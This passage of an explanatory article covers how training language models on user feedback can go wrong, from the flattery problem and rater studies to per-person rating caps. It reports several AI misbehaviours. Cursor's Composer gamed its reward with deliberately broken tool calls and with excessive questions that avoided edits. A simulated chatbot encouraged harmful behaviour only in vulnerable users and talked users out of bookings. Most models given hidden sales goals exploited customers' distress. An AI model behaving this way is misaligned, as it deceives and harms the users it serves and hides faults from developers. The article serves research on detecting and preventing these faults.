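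A cap per person would not have removed the bias. Suppose the 1,000 ordinary raters choose the more flattering answer 60% of the time. None of them exceeds the cap, and the per-person and per-rating averages are both 60%. If a heavy rater who always chooses flattery joins them, the share rises to 67% under the proportional rule. A cap of 50 brings it back to 60%, but the model still learns to flatter. OpenAI has not published how the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were distributed among users, so a few heavy raters may have made the problem worse. But the favorable reaction in the live tests suggests that many people shared the preference.

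OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and committed to blocking a release over behavior problems even when live tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI wrote in its first statement that it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

### How much people reward flattery

The evidence is mixed on whether people reward flattery as consistently as this case might suggest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most earlier studies were observational and couldn't separate the effect of biased ratings from that of the training method. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the ratings themselves, measuring how much more often people in three datasets preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 points among paid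 crowdworkers, 8.6 on Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right and the model should have agreed.

A developer who checked only the overall margin would have missed a serious problem on one subject. When Chatbot Arena users made mistaken moral claims, the margin in favor of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. The two datasets had different raters and instructions, so the bias isn't inevitable in human feedback.

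*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a study of more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated. The researchers looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as ones where the model confirmed that strangers were spying on the user. These got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were much lower when users had acted on the model's advice and regretted it. Users can give a low rating for a harm they notice, but they rate conversations too early to account for most other harms.

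These ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated better answers. Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard reward model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using it to choose among up to 32 answers did not change the rate of such distortions much. Training on raw thumbs-ups therefore looks riskier than using them alongside other judgments.

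Personal settings may also make flattery worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user's profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models.

### Cursor's five-hour training loop

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, can update its shared coding model, Composer, from users' reactions in about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the full cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's work with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights, runs tests to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases the result.

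In live tests, users kept the model's edits in their code 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest and reported without margins of error, but they are more useful than a measure of praise, because a programmer who keeps an edit has usually decided that it works.

The training also taught the model to exploit gaps in the reward. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first discarded examples with broken tool calls. The model learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

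The other gap was that the model received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Asking is often sensible, but the reward didn't discourage asking too often, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. A per-person limit wouldn't have prevented either problem, because both came from how Cursor turned everyone's reactions into rewards.

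Jackson and colleagues do not mention any limit on how much one user can contribute, or how the data are distributed among users. Cursor may have limits that it hasn't described. This matters because someone who runs coding agents all day could supply far more reactions than someone who opens the editor once a week. Programmers at one large company may also share habits that don't suit other users.

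When updates are frequent, one person's feedback can add up despite a limit on each update. A cap of 50 reactions per update would let one person contribute 1,650 in a week with 33 updates. Their share of each update would stay small, but Hilel and colleagues' results suggest that the total number of ratings can matter more than the share. The developer therefore also needs to keep a running total for each person.

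Small changes can also add up without any single test detecting them. If each update raised the share of long answers by 0.1 points, a comparison with the previous version would not detect the change, but the share would rise by more than 3 points in a week. Comparing each version with one from a month earlier would reveal the trend.

### Harm to a few users

Some faults are hard to find because the model behaves well with almost everyone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced one in a simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from users played by language models. In each round, they labeled the highest-scoring conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on these labels with KTO, and then repeated the process with new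 conversations.

In one setting, users asked a chatbot for support with problems such as drug use, and some rewarded it for encouraging the harmful behavior. When all users did this, the chatbot learned to encourage the behavior within a few rounds. When only 2% did, it learned to encourage those users and still gave the others sensible advice. It could tell the groups apart using notes about each user's character in its input. The effect remained when the notes no longer described the vulnerable users as gullible.

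In the running example, 2% of the ordinary raters would be 20 people with 10 ratings each. A cap of 50 ratings per person wouldn't affect them, and equal weighting wouldn't help either. The other 980 people don't outvote these 20 because they rated conversations with different notes. The problem is similar to that of a rare subject, except that the developer may not know which kind of user to look for.

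The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety examples barely reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it raised the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which made the harm harder to notice. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In a booking task, though, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking. When only 2% of users rewarded harm, ordinary tests for flattery and toxicity showed no change.

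Real users may not behave like these simulated ones, and the chatbot was small even for 2024. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested the same idea on 11 models of different sizes. Larger models did less harm to vulnerable people in the support setting, where notes described the users, but more harm where the model had to infer vulnerability or political views from how someone wrote. Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would become harmful. Half of the simulated users rewarded harm, so the study didn't retest the 2% result, and its largest model had only 14 billion weights.

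Newer models can also use signs of vulnerability against people, though not necessarily because of feedback training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models hidden instructions to steer customers toward a particular option. Twelve used a customer's distress or lack of money in their pitch. GPT-6.1-sol was a clear exception and pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies, so this behavior isn't inevitable in a capable model.

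Their method suggests a test for feedback training. They wrote pairs of messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." A developer could give such pairs to the model before and after training on feedback and calculate

targeting = (change in harmful answers to vulnerable users) − (change in harmful answers to matched users)

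Suppose harmful answers rise from 2% to 12% with the vulnerable message and from 2% to 3% with the other. The targeting effect is 9 points. If only 2% of ordinary test conversations contain a sign of vulnerability, the overall rate would be 3.2%, barely above the 3% that other users see. The developer still has to guess which signs matter, so it should also read a sample of highly rated conversations from the training data.

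### Faults that a limit can and can't prevent

| Fault | Does a limit per person prevent it? | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| One person reverses a common default | Yes | Checks for duplicate accounts |
| One person decides how the model handles a rare subject | Only with a separate limit for that subject | More raters, or a review of the facts |
| Many people share a bias, such as a liking for flattery | No | A direct measure of the bias and a correction for it |
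| The model harms the few users who reward it | No | Paired tests, and safety rules that ratings can't change |
| The model exploits a gap in how the company calculates rewards | No | Monitoring, and a corrected reward |

A shared bias is easiest to correct when a program can measure it. *BA-DPO* (2026) tests a version of DPO that adjusts for biases toward features such as length and formatting. In experiments with 60 simulated annotators and with real ones, ordinary DPO learned the annotators' bias in every case, and the adjusted version removed most of it. Flattery is harder to correct this way because, unlike length, it can't be measured without checking whether the user was right.

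Using several measures of success can also help, because an answer that improves one measure without actually being better may worsen another. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, tried this on Ash, their company's mental-health chatbot. They first compared different rewards in simulated conversations that began from 1,500 real ones. Choosing answers only for how much users would agree raised agreement by 7.3 percentage points, but users wrote about three fewer words per message and reported slightly fewer insights. Users also showed fewer signs of distress, which the researchers attribute to people revealing less rather than feeling better. A reward that combined 26 signals avoided this problem.

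In a live test, a model trained with the combined reward brought more users back and increased signs of progress in their conversations. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the company was testing its own product and users can return to a chatbot without recovering. The combined reward was also unsafe under some training methods. When Zhu and colleagues used it for reinforcement learning in simulation, the average answer grew from 116 to 253 words without becoming much more informative.
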